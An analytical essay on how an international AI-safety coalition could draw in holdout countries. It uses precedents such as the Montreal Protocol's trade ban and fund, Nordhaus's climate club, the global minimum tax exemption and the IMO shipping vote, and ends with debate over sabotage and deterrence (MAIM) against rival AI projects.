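The protocol's trade rules made staying out expensive. As amended, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop buying the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, which came to include refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these restrictions without joining if a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the controls.

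Members also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a clean circuit board looks the same whatever solvent the factory used. An import ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would face the same problem.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year about ten extra years to meet each deadline. Rich countries had to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. But both groups had binding, dated commitments, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* notes.

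The delay did not satisfy China and India, which wanted affordable refrigerators and could have offset much of other countries' cuts. In 1990 the members created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing members' extra costs of complying. Rich members promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

A committee of 14 governments, half of them from developing countries, decides what the fund pays for. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme from the agencies that carry out the projects because the programmes were confusing and overlapped, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000). The fund is still running, and in July 2026 the committee approved about $111 million for projects in 93 countries and for two wider programmes, according to *Landmark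 decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (Multilateral Fund, 2026).

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol at the start. It had 170 members by September 1999, and membership became universal in 2009. Governments were slower to accept the amendments that added new chemicals, and only 136 had accepted the 1990 amendments by 1999. Under the trade rules, a country counted as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it had not accepted.

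### Trade ban or cheap substitutes?

The economist Scott Barrett argues, most fully in the 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, that the trade ban made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined. Suppose 101 similar countries trade with one another, and each loses $10 million a year for every country it can't trade with. Suppose also that following the rules costs each country $200 million a year more than that country gains from its own cuts.

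If 30 other countries have joined, staying out costs a country $300 million in lost trade. Joining would cost it $900 million, because it would pay the $200 million and lose $700 million in trade with the 70 countries still outside. If 80 have joined, staying out costs $800 million and joining costs $400 million. The tipping point is 60 members, above which every country wants to join and below which none does. If a fund pays the whole $200 million, the tipping point falls to 50, so benefits and penalties reinforce each other.

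On this account, members rarely have to carry out the threat, because nearly everyone joins first. Barrett also thinks the threat was believable, because members wanted to restrict trade anyway to stop CFC production from moving abroad.

The rival explanation is that giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. DeSombre points out that some of the main producers also invented the substitutes, so they stood to gain from a worldwide ban on CFCs. American firms expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The American government didn't need a trade ban to persuade it, because its own study, cited by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, put the benefits to the United States of acting alone at over a trillion dollars, mostly from avoided skin cancer, against costs of about $21 billion.

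That explains the American position well, but not why dozens of countries with little CFC industry and more urgent problems joined too. It also wasn't obvious in 1987 that substitutes would be cheap. DeSombre says that none was readily apparent and that the eventual cost was far below many predictions. The policy analyst Duncan Brack credits the trade rules with persuading South Korea, which had been expanding its own CFC production but joined in 1992 once it saw that it might lose export markets. Substitutes probably explain why the rich producers joined, the trade ban why exporters such as South Korea did, and the fund why China and India did, though nobody can rerun the treaty without one of them to check.

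DeSombre worried in 2000 that large developing countries might join the Montreal Protocol for the funding and extra time to comply, then refuse to give up CFCs. They mostly met the 2010 deadline. Scientists later traced much of a new rise in emissions of one CFC to eastern China, and those emissions fell again after the discovery became public. Other countries can detect this kind of cheating from air samples, but they can't detect a training run that way.

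Substitutes matter for AI as well. A business that wants an accounting assistant can use a tested model instead of an untested one and hardly notice the difference, but a government that wants to be the first to build a more powerful system has no substitute for building it.

### Waiting until enough have joined

Joining early is risky if the treaty benefits its members only when it is large. A minimum-participation clause removes this risk, because the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. In the example above, a clause requiring 62 members would guarantee each of them 61 partners, one more than the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol's clause required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals.

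A clause of this kind does nothing to bring in governments that would rather stay out of even a large treaty. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had such a clause but no trade penalty, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) concludes that the clause did little to change behaviour.

A participation threshold can also give the last few countries a great deal of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after ratification by rich and former communist countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with 36%, refused to ratify, so without Russia's 17% the others had only 47%. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Barrett notes that Canada and Japan also won generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land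 as a condition of ratifying.

The treaty banning nuclear tests was adopted in 1996 but is still not in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. An AI treaty could face the same problem if it took effect only once countries with, say, 80% of the world's AI computing power had joined, because the United States alone could then block it.

### Nordhaus's climate club

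Barrett's trade ban covered only CFCs and products containing them. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes a broader penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Club members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it doesn't depend on how much carbon went into each product.

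Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains. In one example, the United States decides whether to join a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton. It would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if the club had no tariff on outsiders, but gain $44.1 billion if the club had a 4% tariff, because it would avoid the tariff on its own exports and collect it from the remaining outsiders.

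| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Who joins, in Nordhaus's model |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | Nobody |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 regions |
| $25 | 2% or more | All or nearly all |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable membership |
| $100 | 10% | Still not all |

A small tariff is therefore enough for a modest rule, but even a 10% tariff is not enough for a very demanding one. As the carbon price rises, the cost of complying grows quickly while the penalty for staying out does not. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because so few regions joined. A coalition that wants model testing could probably manage with much milder penalties than one that wants a halt.

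Nordhaus left payments between members out of the model, with a possible exception for poor countries, because bargaining over money can break up a coalition. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, and two countries can overturn any new division in the same way.

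The main criticism is that Nordhaus assumes outsiders won't retaliate with tariffs of their own. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, allow for retaliation and find that tariffs then help only a coalition that is already large. If the coalition is below a certain size, retaliation makes membership less attractive than it would be with no tariffs.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which players could make cooperation on trade conditional on contributing to a shared good. Some groups never tried to link the two, and others tried but failed to coordinate. The risk of a trade war was highest when a single player could impose the link, and very low when a majority had to vote for it and everyone who voted yes had to contribute. This is a good argument for combining a penalty with a minimum-participation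 clause.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) are more optimistic in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* In their model, outsiders can retaliate, but every country joins if the founders set the carbon price carefully. A club founded by the EU and the United States could sustain a carbon price of $53 a ton and cut world emissions by 18.6%. With China as a founder too, the price rises to $89 and the cut to 28%.

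No government has tried the full version. The Climate Club that the G7 set up in 2022 has no penalty tariff. Applying these models directly to AI would also be a mistake, because a climate club covering 90% of emissions prevents most of the damage, but a single laboratory outside an AI club with similar coverage could cause a catastrophe. Nordhaus acknowledges that the model leaves out catastrophic thresholds and that they would raise different problems.

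### Chips for Peace and later offers

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the fullest proposal for combining benefits and penalties in AI. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to prevent non-members from getting dangerous systems or the chips to build them. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute. Others could choose from subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training for officials and companies, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead the design of these benefits, partly because some people in poorer countries feel that similar programmes, such as the IAEA's, have fallen short.

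Later proposals also include benefits. Belfield would require the International AI Agency to promote research and share benefits as well as inspect. MIRI would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and would have the richest members pay much of the early cost of monitoring. It would also fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would make those developers more expensive for a holdout to hire. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to offer partners useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power.

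Governments have started making offers too, but without conditions on frontier safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Three days later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Such technology clearly attracts governments. Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But a country has little reason to accept safety rules if it can get the benefits without them, and O'Keefe expects China's offers to come with fewer conditions.

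### Which benefits are safe to give?

O'Keefe's title refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The programme supplied Iran's first research reactor. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to a bomb, because they attract scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Both could be right if help makes a bomb easier to build but dependence on foreign suppliers makes trying to build one riskier.

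This is a reason to rent out computing power rather than give away chips. On the earlier assumptions about speed, a member that left with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP every three days, while a member that had only rented them would lose access the day it left. O'Keefe argues more generally that benefits must survive a recipient's defection. The notes to the draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies are a little more permissive, treating the right to own monitored chips as a reward for joining. Like Scher and colleagues, however, they propose being stricter about chip-making equipment.

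Access to models is also easy to withdraw, though a customer can train a rival model on their answers before losing access. The coalition could watch for suspicious bulk use and exclude its most capable models from the offer. But the offer is then less valuable, especially to a country that can download a good open-weight model for free.

Offering safety expertise carries less risk and suits governments that want to regulate but can't. The ozone fund paid for small offices in environment ministries, and an AI fund could pay for evaluators and their equipment. It would have to be careful with tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, since a detailed test can show an attacker which steps are difficult.

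A coalition can offer holdouts money without teaching them how to build a model. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share any extraordinarily large profits, and a coalition could distribute those profits among its members. Until they arrive, the sums may be too small to matter to a serious competitor. The ozone fund's last three-year budget was just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. That would buy about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each, less than a quarter of the number American officials approved for Tencent alone.

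A security guarantee could matter more to a government that wants frontier AI because it fears a neighbour. Few countries can offer one, and the record is discouraging. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

Offering holdouts a vote on the rules asks little of existing members and gives away no technology. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, provided they include a majority of both developed and developing countries. The change binds all members after six months, including those that voted against it. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve. But members that joined reluctantly could use their votes to block the change.

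### Paying members without rewarding threats

China and India got their fund by staying out, and other governments could learn to do the same. But the fund was open to every developing member with low consumption, so countries that had joined earlier did not lose out. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which only developing members with low emissions per person would receive money and the largest emitters would get no concessions.

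Payments can still backfire if they depend on the harm a country might do. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of their manufacturing. The researcher Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, for work that should have cost less than €100 million. Some plants seem to have produced more of the gas in order to destroy it. If an AI coalition paid governments to cancel data centres, they would have an incentive to announce new ones just to be paid for cancelling them.

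Paying the documented cost of compliance avoids this, but it covers only C in the earlier inequality. It would not attract a government that expects to earn billions from laboratories looking for lax rules, because that income is G. If the coalition matched G as well, every country with spare electricity would have a reason to threaten to become a haven.

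## What can be done when the holdout is a great power?

A coalition can ban a small country's airlines or refuse to sell it chips without fearing much retaliation. It has far less power over the United States, which is the world's largest importer and home to the companies that design most AI chips and build many of the strongest models. China depends more on foreign chips, but it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. Either country can also retaliate against governments that press it.

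Even the United States gives way to this kind of pressure, though a country smaller than China would have much less to bargain with. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce, and China suspended the new controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

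### How retaliation breaks up a coalition

A great power can defeat a coalition by punishing only a few of its members. Suppose 50 governments support an AI rule that is worth $300 million a year to each of them, and the great power plans to punish five supporters, costing each of them $2 billion. With 50 supporters, each has a one in ten chance of being punished and an expected loss of $200 million, so all 50 stay. If 20 leave for other reasons, the chance for each of the remaining 30 rises to one in six and the expected loss to $333 million, so they want to leave too. The rule survives only while at least 34 governments support it.

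Governments that trade heavily with the great power will probably leave the coalition first, and each departure raises the risk for the others. If enough of them leave early, the great power never has to carry out its threat. Two recent disputes, over tax and shipping, show how large this effect can be.

### Collecting the tax that a holdout leaves uncollected

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. The agreement's designers expected some governments to stay out, so they let other countries collect any part of this minimum tax that a holdout didn't.

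Suppose a group has its headquarters in a holdout and makes €100 million in a tax haven that charges 5%. It has paid €5 million and is €10 million short of the minimum. The haven has the first claim to that €10 million, through a local top-up tax. If it doesn't collect the money, the parent company's home country can. If the home country hasn't adopted the rules either, other countries where the group has staff and property can divide the €10 million between them under the "undertaxed profits rule". Half of each country's share depends on the number of employees there and half on the value of the property. If France has 60% of the staff and 80% of the property, and Germany has the rest, France gets €7 million and Germany €3 million. (The actual rules first exclude some profit to allow for staff and property in the haven.)

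The group pays the €10 million whatever its home government decides. If that government refuses to adopt the rule, the money goes to foreign treasuries instead. France also earns €7 million by enforcing the rule, whereas a country that imposes sanctions usually loses trade. A small holdout therefore has little reason to refuse and almost no way to stop the others.

The United States objected to foreign governments topping up the tax of American groups, and it had a way to stop them. It already taxed its companies' foreign profits under its own system. The undertaxed profits rule could also have reached profits made inside the United States, if American tax credits had brought a company's rate there below 15%.

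### Section 899 and the American exemption

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill containing a retaliatory tax, Section 899. According to Grant Thornton's *Unpacking Section 899 the unfair foreign tax rule*, it would have raised American taxes on people and companies from any country with an "unfair foreign tax", a term that covered the undertaxed profits rule and taxes on digital services. The increase would have started at five percentage points and grown by five each year, up to 20. A French investor who paid 30% on American dividends would have paid 35% at first and eventually 50%, despite having no say in French tax law. The increase would have ended once France repealed its tax.

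Section 899 never became law. In a statement on 28 June, the G7 (2025) accepted that American groups should be exempt, on both domestic and foreign profits, from the undertaxed profits rule and the "income inclusion rule", under which a parent company's country collects the tax. The G7 described the removal of Section 899 as "crucial" to this understanding. In exchange, the Trump administration agreed to ask Congress to drop the section, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Minimum Tax Pact Shows Vow to Curb Profit Shifting, OECD Says* (2025). Canada gave up its separate digital services tax at about the same time, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

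More than 140 countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. It applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, so American groups remain under the full rules for 2024 and 2025.

| Who collects the missing tax | Does the rule apply to American groups from 2026? |
|---|---|
| The country where the group makes the profit, through a local top-up tax | Yes |
| A parent company's country, through the income inclusion rule | No |
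| Other countries where the group operates, through the undertaxed profits rule | No |

In principle any country can apply for the same treatment. To qualify, it must have a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% minimum tax at home and a tax on its companies' foreign income, with no material risk that its multinationals pay less than 15%. So far only the United States has qualified. Milin and Georges argue in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the criteria copy existing American policy, and they doubt that the American system meets the 15% test.

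In their example, a company makes $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in the first and nothing in the second. The global rules apply a 15% minimum to each country separately, so the company owes another $15 in the second. The American system adds the profits together, so the company can offset its use of a tax haven with the tax it pays elsewhere. It has paid $20 on $200, or 10%, so even at the same 15% minimum it would owe only another $10.

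The local taxes are the most valuable part of what remains. More than 65 countries had begun to apply the minimum tax by January 2026, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026), and dozens of them, including many former havens, can still top up the tax on profits that American groups make within their borders. They can't easily exempt those groups as a favour to Washington, because a local tax that leaves American groups out could lose its recognised status (KPMG, 2026).

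But the exemption weakens the pressure on havens that have no local tax. In the earlier example, the group would have paid France and Germany €10 million. If it is American, it now owes them nothing, and American law determines whether it pays the difference. Governments may now have less incentive to adopt a local minimum tax, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, though it is unclear whether any will change their plans. The member countries have promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and correct any substantial problems.

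Milin and Georges still prefer this outcome to the collapse of the minimum tax or a round of American penalties. That seems right. The United States was exempted from the rules that let foreign governments tax profits made outside their own territory, but it accepted the taxes each government collects on profits made within its territory. Those taxes raise money for the country that imposes them, whether or not any other country does the same.

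An AI coalition could create a similar backstop for safety testing. If a developer's home government hadn't tested a model, the countries where the developer sold it could test it, share the results and charge the developer for the work. This wouldn't cover a model that never left the laboratory, because foreign testers would have no access to it.

### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, tried to put the first worldwide price on an industry's carbon emissions. Its Net-Zero Framework would have set gradually stricter limits on emissions from ships' fuel and charged ships that exceeded them. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, reports that the framework would have raised up to $15 billion a year from 2030. Shipowners could not have avoided the charge by registering their ships in a country that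 rejected the plan, because ports would have checked every large ship that visited.

In April 2025, 63 countries voted to approve the plan and 16 against. The United States had walked out of the talks two days earlier and warned of "reciprocal measures". In August, four members of the US cabinet threatened retaliation if the plan passed. By October they were considering port fees, visa restrictions, sanctions and a ban on some ships entering American ports, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. An American official also mentioned tariffs.

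The plan still needed formal adoption, and governments met in London that October to vote on it. Instead they approved a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year.

| | April 2025: approve the plan? | October 2025: postpone adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| China, India, Panama | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea, Greece, Cyprus | Yes | Abstained |
| All votes | 63 yes, 16 no | 57 yes, 49 no, 21 abstentions |

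The threats don't explain the whole change. Turnout rose from 103 countries to 127, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, so some of the votes came from countries that had not taken part in April. Researchers at University College London, whose analysis appears in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, think American and Saudi pressure was central but that the causes are hard to separate. Fear of port fees is a much better explanation for Panama, which earns part of its income from its ship register, than for China, which had responded to new American port fees with its own that same week.

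A narrow majority might not have been enough anyway. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) explains that countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of that tonnage. Liberia already opposed the plan, so the United States could come close to a veto by intimidating two small countries, Panama and the Marshall Islands.

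The IMO Net-Zero Framework came back in late 2026, but governments again did not vote on it. In November Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, said it "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced", according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). DiBella wanted voluntary compliance, a single emissions target and no IMO fund. MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) reports that DiBella warned countries with large ship registers of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan.

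The meeting ended on 4 December with a three-page outline for a new legal text, which governments will negotiate in April 2027. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the plan's two levels of emissions target with one that would split into two at a later date. Instead of paying into a fund, companies could meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping, and might earn a return on the investment. Both changes bring the plan closer to what its opponents wanted, though the outline leaves the question of a carbon price open.

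Most countries still supported the main features of the original design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the issue would have made it harder to agree later on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since the IMO relies on governments to enforce its rules. But delay has risks too, and Tonga's delegation feared that the next meeting would get stuck on the same disagreements.

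The minimum tax and the shipping plan would both have applied to American companies whether or not Washington agreed. Staying out wouldn't protect its companies, so a great power in that position has a reason to attack the rule itself. The minimum tax was already law in dozens of countries when Washington attacked it, and much of it survived. The shipping plan was not yet in force, and a government could abandon it without repealing anything. An AI coalition would be wise to pass its rules at home before it asks a great power to accept them, though two cases can't prove that timing made the difference.

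### Accepting different rules as equivalent

A coalition could treat a great power's own rules as good enough, as the tax agreement does. The United States is unlikely to copy the EU's AI Act, but it has state laws on frontier AI and a federal arrangement for testing models. If the coalition recognised these measures, American developers could sell in member countries without a second set of inspections, and Washington would not have to admit that it had given in.

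The best example is aviation, where American and European regulators rely heavily on each other's approval of new aircraft. This saves manufacturers years of duplicate work. But European regulators also relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. After the crashes, Europe's agency did its own review before it let the aircraft fly again, and required some changes that the Americans had not.

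The main weakness is that the coalition may call rules equivalent because the consequences of saying otherwise would be too severe. A small difference in method can hide a large gap between two sets of rules. The American tax system, for example, lets a company average the taxes it pays in a haven with those it pays in a high-tax country. Similarly, an AI law that allowed a company to report average results for ten models could let one very dangerous model pass.

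A coalition could reduce this risk by insisting on a few results and leaving the method to each country. It might require, for example, that someone independent of the developer tests every frontier model before release and can block it. The American arrangements would probably not meet that requirement today, because the state laws rely mainly on disclosure and the federal testing is voluntary. The coalition would then have to delay recognition or attach a deadline to it, like the tax agreement's 2029 review.

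### Reciprocal limits between the United States and China

The two great powers could agree on limits for each other instead of accepting a coalition's rules. Each would hold back only as long as it could see the other doing so. They would not need to share values or settle their other disputes. Together they could probably bring in most other countries, as Scher and colleagues expect.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, and each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors checked what left each factory without seeing most of the work inside. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise count the chips that went in without reading anyone's code. But the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States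 later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI, but they have put very little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help one government find out whether a cyberattack by an AI agent was accidental or ordered, but it places no limits on either country.

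Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

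By comparison, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts. The newer promise is much broader, but it gives each side less to hold the other to. None of the reported commitments limits training or requires anyone to test a model.

Verification is the main weakness of this option. The same data centre can run a hospital's software one day and train a forbidden model the next, whereas a missile factory is hard to hide and makes one kind of product. The two governments could start with something easier to check, such as telling each other about large new data centres, which satellites can usually see. Other countries would have little say in the agreement, and its limits might protect the leaders' advantage as much as anyone's safety.

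### A coalition of middle powers

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each control a step in making AI chips, and a German company makes the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines. Together these five countries could refuse to supply chips or equipment for developers that do not accept independent testing. This would apply Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement against the country he expected to lead it.

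In the best case, such a coalition could act without waiting for the United States or China. Frontier developers constantly replace and add chips, so even a short interruption in supply would be expensive, and a credible threat of one might persuade them to accept testing.

The middle powers, however, depend on the great powers at least as much as the great powers depend on them. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego, so the United States could stop their production. TSMC and the Korean memory makers use American equipment. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also rely on American military protection, and in Miller's study, countries dependent on the United States usually gave up nuclear ambitions under American pressure.

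China also has leverage over the countries that might press it to adopt safety rules. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of some decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips costing a few cents each, because it feared that the company would move technology and production abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers on several continents ran short of parts. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it this control.

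Middle powers would do better if they agreed beforehand to share the cost of retaliation. In the example with 50 supporters, the great power's penalties total $10 billion, or $200 million per member if shared equally. Each member gains $300 million from the rule, so it would still come out ahead if the great power singled it out. The EU took a partial step with a 2023 law that lets the whole bloc impose trade restrictions in response to economic threats against one member. But Greece and Cyprus broke with most of the EU over the shipping plan, so even close partners may not stay united when their industries have different interests.

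A less ambitious coalition could leave the chip supply alone and pool its testing. If the EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and others accepted one another's evaluations, a developer that refused to be tested would lose access to all their markets at once. Each government would act within its own territory, like the countries that kept their local top-up taxes. This would lower the risk of retaliation but not remove it, because American officials have threatened penalties over European digital rules that also apply only in Europe.

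### Going ahead without the holdout

Willing governments can also adopt the rules among themselves and let others join later. The EU, for example, has charged ships for their carbon emissions since 2024, including half of the emissions from voyages between European and foreign ports. The International Chamber of Shipping wants a worldwide scheme partly to replace regional charges like this one, so going ahead without the holdouts can give an industry a reason to support common rules.

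The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but more than 160 other countries did, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty worked fairly well for members that did not fear attack by a country outside it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

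For frontier AI, going ahead without the holdout is much safer when the rule is a testing requirement than when it is a halt. If every country except the United States halted, frontier development would hardly slow.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* fall between these extremes. He wants legislation that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, partly because of what authoritarian states might do in the meantime.

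A wait of that length would use up a large part of the American lead. Epoch AI put the average gap between Chinese and American models at seven months. If Chinese laboratories kept working and American ones lost the full time each wait, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would reduce the gap to about a month. The United States could therefore probably start without China, but within a few generations of models it would need Chinese restraint or a larger lead.

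The real loss might be smaller, because developers could use the wait for safety work they would otherwise have to do later. Chinese laboratories that train their models on the answers of American models would also have to wait if the developer did not release the stronger model in the meantime.

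## Is sabotage or military force a defensible last step?

If a holdout keeps building a dangerous system despite closed markets, chip controls and sanctions, some proposals would have other governments physically stop the project. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows this as a last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rival powers will threaten each other's most ambitious AI projects with or without a treaty. Governments have attacked nuclear sites for similar reasons, with mixed results, and international law allows such attacks only in narrow circumstances.

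### Protective actions in the draft agreement

The draft calls sabotage, seizures and strikes "protective actions". A member may take them without a vote by the other members if it has "credible evidence" that a country or company is building superintelligence or is about to. It must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, though it can delay this for security reasons. It must end the action once the threat is gone, and it may not use the action to take territory, change a government or seize resources.

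Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so members can't wait until a holdout harms them. A government that sees superintelligence as a prize might put up with any economic penalty. They also think no treaty could stop a frightened government from acting, but that explicit rules would at least let holdouts know what to expect and make abuse harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such rules, and nuclear sites in two member countries, Iraq and Iran, were attacked anyway.

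The safeguards are weak, however. The coalition's council reviews an action only afterwards, and the United States and China could presumably each veto a finding against themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a version in which a majority of a larger council could find an action unjustified, but that finding could not undo an air strike.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Governments would threaten to disable an AI project before it succeeds, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack, as they do in nuclear deterrence.

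*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the argument in the most detail. If only one country had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to behave, so they would want to disable its AI project before it got that far. They probably could, because frontier data centres are too large to hide or protect easily. Each government would know this and hold back from starting such a project.

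Hendrycks and his co-authors would start with covert sabotage and escalate only if the rival carried on, giving the rival several chances to stop. They also want governments to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, and to accept inspections so that nobody has to rely on spies alone. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of attack as a route to a treaty, because governments won't readily accept inspectors without a strong reason.

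*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, agrees that such a standoff may arise by default. But it would be stable only if each side could both see and sabotage the other's project.

### Uncertain thresholds and poor intelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat it as clearly unacceptable for a huge fleet of AI systems to design the next generation of AI with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that laboratories automate their research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a rival can say this has begun. A model that programs well will probably also be good at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that. MIRI also worries that full automation could lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time between the two at months to years.

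They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. But a laboratory can automate its research without anyone outside noticing, whereas everyone notices a cyberattack that blacks out a country.

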